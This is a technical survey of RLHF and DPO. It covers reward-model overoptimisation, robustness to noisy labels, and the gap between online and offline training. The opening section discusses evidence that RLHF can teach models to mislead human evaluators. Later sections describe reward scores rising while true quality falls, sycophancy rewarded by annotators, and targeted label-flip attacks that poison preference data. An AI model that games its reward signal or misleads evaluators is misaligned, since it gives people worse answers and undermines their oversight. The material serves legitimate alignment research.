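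A later re-examination on the ICLR Blogposts site, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the reading experiments. The reward models did not receive the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The policy received only the beginning, which lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When both models received the full passage, and with a newer Llama model and revised prompts, PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The original team replied that real evaluators also have limited information.

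The re-examination reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. When it reintroduced the missing text problem but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but not all of the original result. The reading experiments show what can happen when neither model can check the answer, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. The programming result has fewer known flaws, although the policy saw a shortened problem description in about a third of cases.

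### Overoptimisation

Even a reward model trained on perfect labels scores some responses too high, and PPO makes those responses more common. After enough training, the score can keep rising while true quality falls.

Measuring reward model overoptimisation with people would take a huge number of labels, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' responses.

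They measured how far each policy had moved as d = √KL, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two curves fitted the gain in gold score, with constants a and b that differ between the methods:

PPO: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Best-of-n generates n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The team chose the best-of-n curve using results for n up to 1,000, and the curve then predicted results for n up to 60,000. The PPO curve is less reliable very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

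The PPO gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 12.2 | −0.03 |

The true score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20. By 150, the policy is slightly worse than when it started, although the reward model's score would typically still be rising.

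Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model might keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the reward model cannot easily explain the fall. If the true score and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the reward model's score is real on average, so the policy still improves, though more slowly than it appears to.

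A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO curve also fits DPO and similar methods, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

These experiments use the gold model in place of human judges, so they don't account for the judges' own mistakes. If annotators reward flattery, a policy can become more flattering while its gold-model score, which the experiments treat as the true score, keeps rising.

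### Results with newer reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how the amount of preference data changes the achievable gain. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they use a 70-billion-parameter gold model and train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain grows roughly as

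√min( log M, K )

Because of the logarithm, adding data improves the result slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

The trend persisted when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The experiments clearly ruled out gains proportional to M or √M, but in several settings they could not distinguish √log M from log M. They used best-of-n and reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy, so the formula remains untested for PPO.

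Newer reward models often write out a judgement before giving a score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares versions that reason first with versions that answer immediately. The reasoning versions were more accurate on fixed tests, but the policies trained with them were usually worse. Some partly trained reward models also produced better policies than the finished ones. Accuracy on a fixed test therefore remains a poor guide to how reliable a reward model will be when a policy is optimised against it. Increasing the reward model's size helped more, and the gains continued even when it was larger than the policy.

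KL divergence is not always a reliable sign of overoptimisation either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the usual KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. At similar KL divergences, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely, but models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did not collapse immediately. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable.

### Remedies and their costs

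Developers can collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues predict that splitting a run into k such rounds adds b · d · ln k to the final gain. In the worked example, covering the distance to the original run's peak in two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 1.79 to 3.03. This prediction assumes that distances add up across rounds and that a and b stay constant. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

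Generating a pair of responses and training a policy-sized reward model on it takes an extra 16NT of compute, compared with 56NT for PPO with four passes over one response. The main cost is human labour. Most of the responses compared for InstructGPT came from the fine-tuned starting models, and some came from later PPO policies. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on four times as many did.

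A larger reward model needs no new labels. In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, b fell as the reward model grew, while a stayed almost constant. If b fell from 0.40 to 0.35 in the worked example, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 20 to 41, and the gain there would rise from 1.79 to 2.24. Making the reward model ten times the policy's size raises PPO's compute from 20NT to 38NT per response. If the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, it is equally large and the total is 110NT. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to save compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

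Early stopping saves compute and can preserve more of the gain. In the worked example, stopping at a KL divergence of 20 instead of 100 keeps a gain of 1.79 instead of 0.79. A stronger KL penalty had a similar effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments but didn't improve the best score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. It is hard to know when to stop, because the reward model's score doesn't show when the gain peaks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the policy against held-out human judgements, which adds labelling costs throughout the run.

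None of these remedies corrects a bias that annotators share, because fresh labels from the same people repeat it. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained policy as little as possible. To use it, a developer must already know about the bias and be able to detect it in responses. For cases where annotators lack some of the relevant information, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact model of the annotator's beliefs. The algorithm then found the best policy in three of four toy cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information to identify what the annotator wanted, so more comparisons would not have helped.

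## Offline DPO on a fixed set of comparisons

Offline DPO uses no reward model and generates no new responses, so it depends more directly than PPO-RLHF on the labels and on which responses are in the dataset.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective that all four methods share, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. For any reward r, the policy that maximises it is

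π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies each response's reference probability π₀(y|x) by exp( r(x, y) / β ), which grows with the response's reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is optimal because the objective for a single prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

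A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z(x). DPO avoids the problem by rearranging the formula to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) cancels. Substituting the policy in training, π, for π* gives the margin m and the loss for a pair:

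m = β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x) ) ]

loss = −log σ(m)

This is the reward model's loss from the previous section, with β times a log-probability ratio in place of each score.

### One pair with numbers

Suppose β = 0.1 and, for the two arithmetic responses from the start, the reference model gives the correct one a log-probability of −40 and the fake Python session −35. The wrong response is then about 150 times as likely. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

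After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −38 for the correct response and −43 for the wrong one, so the correct response is now about 150 times as likely. The log-ratios are +2 and −8, the margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, and the loss is 0.31.

The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the margin. This weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 1.0. If the annotator had reversed the label, the same policy would have a margin of −1.0, a loss of 1.31 and an update weight of 0.73. Once the policy has learned the right order, a flipped label therefore moves it more than a correct one. This is a drawback of the weighting, but Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without it.

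### Disagreement, error and unanimity

If 80% of annotators prefer one response, the other 20% may have a different preference. In DPO, this split measures how strong the overall preference is and sets a target margin of log( 0.8 / 0.2 ) = 1.39. Flipped labels are errors that distort the split. If 10% of labels are flipped, the observed share falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and the target margin shrinks to 1.05. The labels for this pair are not enough to determine whether 74% is the true preference or a distorted 80%, so correcting for flips requires further information or an assumption.

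Unanimous labels cause a different problem. Only an infinite margin fits them exactly, so training keeps increasing the margin. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability however large β is, which means the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

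Unanimous labels are common in small samples even when opinion is divided, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, three annotators chosen at random will all pick it about half the time.

PPO-RLHF has the same weakness in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice reward models usually underfit the comparisons and give finite scores, which keeps the KL penalty effective. DPO skips the reward model and so loses that protection.

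Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the margin a fixed target. If h is the difference between the two log-ratios, so that m = βh, the IPO loss is proportional to

( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, IPO's target for h is 5. The policy in the worked example has reached h = 10, so IPO would pull it back towards the reference model. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one is always preferred, DPO's optimal policy always gives the preferred response, while IPO's gives it 62% of the time with β = 1 and 99% with β = 0.1.

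IPO also does not assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is partly why *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends it to training with constraints. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses, so their experiments do not show how much it helps a language model.

### Responses missing from the dataset

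Accurate labels are not enough if the dataset has poor coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs broader coverage than PPO. They assume that the dataset's responses come from the reference model π₀, and measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x). DPO's guarantee requires a limit C on this ratio for every possible policy π, while PPO's requires one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of π₀. If the learned rewards have a mean squared error of ε, each method's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε, where PPO's C is never larger than DPO's and can be much smaller.

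Suppose there are three possible responses, the dataset compares only the first two, and the best policy gives these two probabilities of 70% and 30%. A policy that gives them 35% and 15%, and the third response 50%, has the same DPO loss because the ratio between the first two is unchanged. If the reference model never produces the third response, this policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. PPO would penalise the third response as soon as the policy generated it. Song and colleagues use a similar example to prove that DPO can produce a policy with infinite KL divergence even when the rewards it implies for the first two responses are almost exact.

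Their guarantee for PPO assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. A real language model also gives every response some probability, so the ratio is never infinite, though it can be enormous. The proof therefore shows what DPO cannot guarantee, but not how it usually behaves.

The same freedom lets DPO make both responses in a pair less likely, which researchers often observe. In the worked example, log-probabilities of −42 and −47 would also give a margin of 1.0, although both are lower than under the reference model. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse. In a favourable case from Song and colleagues, the features of one response lie halfway between those of the best and worst responses. Training the model to prefer the middle response to the worst one also raises the probability of the best one, even though the best one is missing from the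 dataset. Without shared features, DPO can raise the probability of poor responses instead.

One precaution is to sample the pairs from the reference model. When the model that generated a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, so that its outputs resemble the data. This fine-tuning adds 6NT of compute per pair for each pass.

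Song and colleagues propose HyPO, a hybrid method that adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still below published PPO results. With one fresh response per pair, HyPO adds 10NT to DPO's 16NT (2NT to generate the response, 2NT for the reference model and 6NT for training).

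### Correcting random flips

Suppose annotators would unanimously prefer the correct response in many pairs like the worked example, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. At a margin of 1.0, correct labels push the margin up with a combined weight of 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.20, while flipped labels push it down with a combined weight of 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.18. These nearly cancel, so learning has almost stopped, whereas clean labels would still push the margin up with a weight of 0.27.

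Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this with a new loss. If e is the flip rate, ℓ is the DPO loss for the pair as labelled and ℓ′ is the loss with the label reversed, robust DPO minimises

[ (1 − e) ℓ − e ℓ′ ] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.25, the robust loss for the worked pair is −0.19 if the label is correct and 1.81 if it is flipped. The average is 0.75 × (−0.19) + 0.25 × 1.81 = 0.31, the same as DPO's loss on a clean label.

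The correction is right on average but makes each label's effect noisier. The two possible losses are now 2.0 apart, compared with 1.0 for ordinary DPO. In general, this gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), and so does the bound on the policy's error. For log-linear policies, whose scores are weighted sums of d fixed features, and a dataset of n pairs that covers those features well, the shortfall in reward is at most proportional to

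1/(1 − 2e) × √( d / n )

Keeping this bound constant as e rises means multiplying the number of labels by 1/(1 − 2e)²:

| Flip rate | Error bound with the same number of labels | Labels needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 16% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 40% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 45% | 10 times | 100 times |

The 16% row uses the earlier estimate for InstructGPT's contractors. Robust DPO needs no extra compute per pair, because ℓ and ℓ′ use the same log-probabilities. But one pass over four times as many pairs takes four times as much compute.

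The correction can also worsen the problem with unanimous labels. Ordinary DPO updates shrink towards zero as the margin grows, but with e = 0.25 the weight of a robust DPO update never falls below 0.5. Training on a single label can therefore keep raising the margin unless flipped labels on similar pairs offset it. An earlier method, conservative DPO, minimises (1 − e)ℓ + eℓ′. On a pair with one label, this stops the margin at log((1 − e)/e), or about 1.1 when e = 0.25. This limits overfitting but does not remove the bias from flipped labels.

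Chowdhury and colleagues tested these methods by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, using 10,000 preference pairs and a 40% flip rate. A sentiment classifier scored the results after 1,000 steps:

| Method | Score with 40% flips |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.78 |
| PPO with a robust reward model loss | 0.94 |

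DPO and PPO both scored 0.99 with clean labels. Limiting the margin, as IPO and conservative DPO do, did not undo the effect of flipped labels. Robust DPO matched clean training without 25 times as many labels, probably because the task was easy. With clean labels, DPO reached 0.99 within 200 steps, or 3,200 pairs. The 25-fold increase matters more when labels are scarce relative to the difficulty of the task.

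Lowering β does not fully compensate for flipped labels. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, distinguish flipped labels from low-quality responses in the data used to fine-tune the starting model. A lower β helped with poor fine-tuning data because it let the policy move further from a bad reference model, but with 40% of labels flipped, it did not restore the performance of training on clean data. Their method, Dr. DPO, gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. It needs no estimate of the flip rate, but a high loss can also come from a correct label on a difficult pair.

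### Flips that depend on the example

Real labeling errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Annotators may make more errors on long responses, for example. If labels are flipped at random less than half the time, most labels stay correct for every kind of pair. But if errors are concentrated in one kind of pair, most of the labels for that kind can be wrong. The policy then learns the wrong order for those pairs, even if the overall flip rate is low.

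Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated this by using features such as response length to decide which labels to flip. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured how often its log-ratios put clean test pairs in the right order:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
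| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO, which assumes the same flip rate for all pairs, helped at moderate flip rates, but at 40% it did worse than guessing. FA-DPO, the team's own method, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its features. It alternates between training this estimator and training the policy. When the estimate for a pair is above 50%, the update is reversed.

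These tests gave FA-DPO an advantage, because its estimator used response length, which was also one of the features used to simulate the flips. Without added flips, FA-DPO still ranked pairs more accurately than DPO, but its responses were no better, with a win rate of 66.9% against the starting model compared with 67.0% for DPO.

Ranking accuracy can also stay high when the responses get much worse. On HH_Golden, where the two responses in each pair differ more in quality, flipping 10% of labels reduced DPO's accuracy only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but its win rate fell from 87.0% to 34.1%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, the win rates were 56.1% for DPO, 55.9% for robust DPO and 68.5% for FA-DPO.

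### Adversarial flips

An attacker who can change labels can choose the most damaging ones. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, compared three ways of flipping 30% of the labels in a dataset of 160,000 pairs from Reddit. The first flipped labels at random. The second flipped the labels of pairs whose responses differed most in their features, because these pairs have the largest effect on training. The third, a targeted attack, chose flips whose combined effect would push the policy in the opposite direction from clean training.

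The table gives the KL divergence between the policy that DPO learned from clean labels and the policy trained on flipped ones, so lower is better:

| Method | Random | Largest effect | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a distance penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

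In ordinary DPO, the targeted flips caused about seven times as much divergence as the same number of random flips. Robust DPO was the best method under random flips and the worst under targeted ones, even though it used the correct flip rate of 30%. It strengthens every update on the assumption that the errors will cancel on average, but the attacker chose errors that reinforce each other.

Yang and colleagues propose trimming, which removes the pairs that could have the largest effect if flipped. It worked well when the attacker had flipped exactly those pairs. In the targeted attack, trimming removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Combining trimming with a penalty on distance from the reference model's parameters reduced the divergence to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130. WDPO, a method designed for changes in the data distribution,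 reduced it further, to 0.103.

These defences shift the policy even when nobody has tampered with the labels. On clean data, the distance penalty alone produced a divergence of 0.069 from the clean policy, and trimming 30% of the pairs produced a divergence of 0.018. The experiments used log-linear policies on fixed text features and did not measure response quality. Yang and colleagues describe the 30% flip rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common such attacks are.

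### Which corrections need a known flip rate

| Method | Information needed about flips |
|---|---|
| Robust DPO | The flip rate, which must be below 50% and the same for all pairs |
| Conservative DPO | An assumed flip rate |
| Dr. DPO | No flip rate, but a setting for how strongly to discount high-loss pairs |
| FA-DPO | No flip rate, but features that predict which labels are wrong |
| Trimming | An upper limit on the number of flips |

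Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their proof and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Agreement between annotators can also give a rough estimate, as it did for InstructGPT. Overestimating the rate makes robust DPO push too hard on pairs with near-unanimous labels. With trimming, underestimating the number of flips invalidates the guarantee, and overestimating it discards more clean data.

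## What fresh responses add when the source of labels stays the same

With the corrections in the previous section, DPO still trains on stored responses. A developer can instead keep the same source of labels and use more compute to generate new responses during training and score them automatically. Comparisons that hold the labels or the scorer fixed show how much the extra compute helps.

### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

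Ivison and colleagues ran an early matched test with Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one copy of the model with DPO. They then trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to train another copy with PPO, on prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and averaged the results over six categories of benchmark:

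| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It averaged 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also averaged 2.3 points higher in safety, entirely because of Chatbot Arena, where DPO lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO lowered it to 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were slightly lower than DPO's on average.

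The choice of dataset made a much larger difference than the choice between PPO and DPO. DPO averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, a spread about 14 times PPO's average advantage of 0.7 points. The datasets also differ in prompts, responses and size, so better labels may account for only part of the spread. Two versions of UltraFeedback allow a closer comparison of labels because they share prompts and a pool of responses. One ranks responses by a single overall score, and the other by the average of separate scores for different qualities. DPO averaged 60.3 with the first and 61.0 with the second, a difference the same size as PPO's average advantage.

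PPO can also use prompts that have no labelled responses, but this helps only if the reward model can score the new responses accurately. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, PPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62%. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, running PPO on mathematics prompts gave worse results than running it on UltraFeedback's own prompts.

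### How fresh the responses need to be

PPO and DPO differ in both their update rules and the age of their responses. Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of age by using DPO throughout and varying s, the number of updates the policy goes through before its weights are copied to the model that generates responses. Their mathematics runs used 64 prompts per update, so with s = 100 the generating model responds to 6,400 prompts before it receives new weights. By then it is 99 updates behind the policy.

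The same verifier labelled the responses in every mathematics run. The table shows accuracy on three sets of test problems:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

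On Math500, offline DPO improved a little over half as much as online DPO. Updating the generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. The standard errors on Math500 are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the small differences among the last four rows are not meaningful. These errors measure variation between sampled answers, and repeated training runs could vary more.

The online and semi-online DPO runs on mathematics used fresher responses than offline DPO, but they also updated the reference model, so the KL penalty held the policy close to a recent version of itself. Offline DPO kept the original reference model. When the reference model stayed fixed in online DPO, responses became very short and accuracy fell. Short responses were more likely to be correct early in training, and the policy in the unstable run shortened its responses too much as a result. GRPO kept its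 reference model fixed and still reached 58.1 on Math500, but with a β of 0.001 instead of 0.1. The results therefore don't show exactly how much of the improvement came from fresh responses.

The instruction-following runs give a cleaner comparison, because all of them kept the reference model fixed. They used 1,000 user prompts, and the same reward model scored the responses in every run. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response, with an adjustment for length. Arena-Hard is a similar test on harder prompts. The judges here were GPT-4 for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard:

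| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Fresh responses again helped, and neither DPO nor GRPO was consistently better. An interval of 100 updates was too unstable on this task, at least with the team's settings. At 32 prompts per update, that interval covers the whole set of prompts about three times.

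Some of the improvement may reflect the reward model's biases. It gave higher scores to long responses, and responses grew longer during online training. The team compensated by choosing the version of each policy with the best length-adjusted reward. But language models judged the responses on both benchmarks, and they may share other biases with the reward model that people don't have.

### What the extra responses cost

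Suppose a DPO update uses the best and worst of eight responses, and the reward model is the same size as the policy. By the earlier operation counts, generating the responses, scoring them and updating the policy each take 16NT operations. The total of 48NT is three times the compute of an update on a stored pair. If each generation operation takes nine times as long as other operations, the whole process takes 11 times as long as an update on a stored pair.

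With a verifier in place of the reward model, online DPO takes 32NT and GRPO takes 80NT, because GRPO trains on all eight responses and online DPO on only two. A longer interval between copies lets the developer generate all the responses for that interval in parallel, without waiting for each update to finish, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

Sampling more responses per prompt soon stopped helping in these experiments. On Math500, GRPO reached 55.7 with four responses per prompt, 58.1 with eight and 57.6 with 12. Training DPO on every possible pairing of a correct response with a wrong one, instead of one random pair, made no substantial difference either.

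### Combining verified answers with reward-model scores

A developer who wants one model for both mathematics and conversation can use both scorers in the same run. Lanchantin and colleagues did this with online DPO, using the verifier for mathematics problems and the reward model for user requests. They compared training on one task, on the two in sequence and on both together:

| Training | Math500 | Arena-Hard |
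|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Requests only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Requests, then mathematics | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then requests | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training only on the reward model's scores made the policy much worse at mathematics and wiped out the gains from earlier mathematics training. Mixing mathematics and requests in each batch preserved nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and gave a higher Arena-Hard score than training on requests alone.

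Part of that higher score may come from extra data, since the mixed run used 50,000 requests and the requests-only run used 1,000. The run that trained on requests and then on mathematics is better evidence that verified rewards help with conversation. Its second stage added no requests, yet the run scored 62.3 on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.4 for requests alone. The team suggests that the gain arose because Arena-Hard includes mathematics and programming questions.

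### Why fresh responses might add nothing

In the experiments with varying intervals, a verifier or a separately trained reward model judged every new response. It is harder to explain why PPO beats DPO when PPO's reward model was trained on the same comparisons as DPO, because generating more responses adds no human judgements and a reward model can't provide information that was not in its training data.

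Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under certain assumptions the two methods produce the same policy. Let π̂ be the policy that DPO learns from a dataset. From the derivation in the previous section, the reward that it implies is

r̂(x, y) = β log( π̂(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy. Reward model training then minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so it also arrives at r̂. Substituting r̂ into the objective that the methods share gives

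E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = −β · KL( π ‖ π̂ )

The π₀ terms cancel, leaving only the distance between π and π̂. The right-hand side reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π̂, so reinforcement learning recovers the policy DPO already found.

The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum at every stage and that the model can represent the policies that fit the comparisons best. It doesn't require a large dataset or good coverage. For simplicity, it also assumes a single best solution. If several policies fit the comparisons equally well, the two methods have the same set of solutions but may reach different ones. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the coverage problem that Song and colleagues identified, in which DPO can move probability to responses outside the dataset without changing its loss.

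### A judge can be easier to learn than a generator

Swamy and colleagues then tested how far practice departs from the theorem. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. The policy and reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same human comparisons. They used DPO in both arms of the experiment so that the update rule could not account for any difference between them.

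In the offline arm, DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. In the other arm, the starting policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the highest and lowest. The paper calls this online DPO, but the policy generated all the summaries before training began. This method's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was still 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed about the same when the team used smaller fractions of the human data.

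Three further experiments tested possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training controls the distance from the reference model less well | Use the same DPO penalty in both arms | The gap remained |
| More pairs make the optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts with new responses | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Take all the original pairs from the starting policy | New responses still improved the DPO-trained policy |

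In the last experiment, when the original pairs already came from the starting policy, new responses from that same policy gave about the same result as offline DPO. Results improved only when the team first trained the policy with DPO and then sampled from the trained policy. Part of the 10-to-12-point gap in the main experiment may therefore come from replacing other models' summaries with the policy's own.

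The team favours the explanation that a good response is easier to recognise than to produce (a generation-verification gap). In their maze example, a judge needs to learn only that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a few examples may be enough. Learning to walk the maze directly from comparisons requires evidence about which way to turn at every junction.

With limited data, the reward model can learn a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well under that rule. DPO has to find the policy directly, and many of the policies that fit the comparisons don't correspond to any simple rule. If this explanation is right, using compute to generate new responses reduces the number of labels needed.

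Several results fit this explanation. Reward models predicted preferences on held-out pairs better than DPO-trained policies did, even though both started from the same model and used the same data. Reward models much smaller than the policy were also almost as good at choosing the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

The explanation also implies that new responses should stop helping when judging is as hard as generating. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were limited to two words, and new responses improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second, the labels came from ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written summary. To predict this score well, a judge would need to know the human summary, and a model that knew it could write it. New responses brought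 no improvement, but another pass of offline DPO brought a little, so the policy had not reached its limit.

Better data coverage could also explain the two-word result, since there are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones for a fixed dataset to cover. The ROUGE-L test is more convincing because the summaries kept their normal length. A further implication, that the gap between the methods should disappear with enough human comparisons, remains untested. The gap did not narrow at any dataset size the team tried, but they suggest that even the full dataset is far too small.

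### Why the timing of the responses matters

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested other explanations on four datasets. They relabelled all the data with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which they treated as the true judge. They then used the IPO loss to train 770-million-parameter policies, either on the relabelled data or on fresh responses. A smaller preference model, trained on the relabelled data, judged the fresh responses.

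The online policies reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at any given KL divergence from the starting policy. The team did not match the two approaches by compute, so these results don't show which performs better with the same amount of it.

One experiment separated the effect of the fresh data's content from the effect of its timing. The researchers saved every labeled response pair from an online run and used the collection as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them thoroughly removed most of the advantage on three of the four datasets, even though the pairs and labels were the same. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the good results at s = 100 in mathematics.

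This experiment complicates the explanation based on a generation-verification gap. The separate preference model labeled the shuffled data, so the policy benefited from a judge that was easier to learn, but this was not enough when the policy trained on the responses at the wrong time. Swamy and colleagues, however, got a large improvement without updating the responses during training. The two findings are compatible if the policy benefits from a good separate judge but can use its labels only on responses close to those it currently produces.

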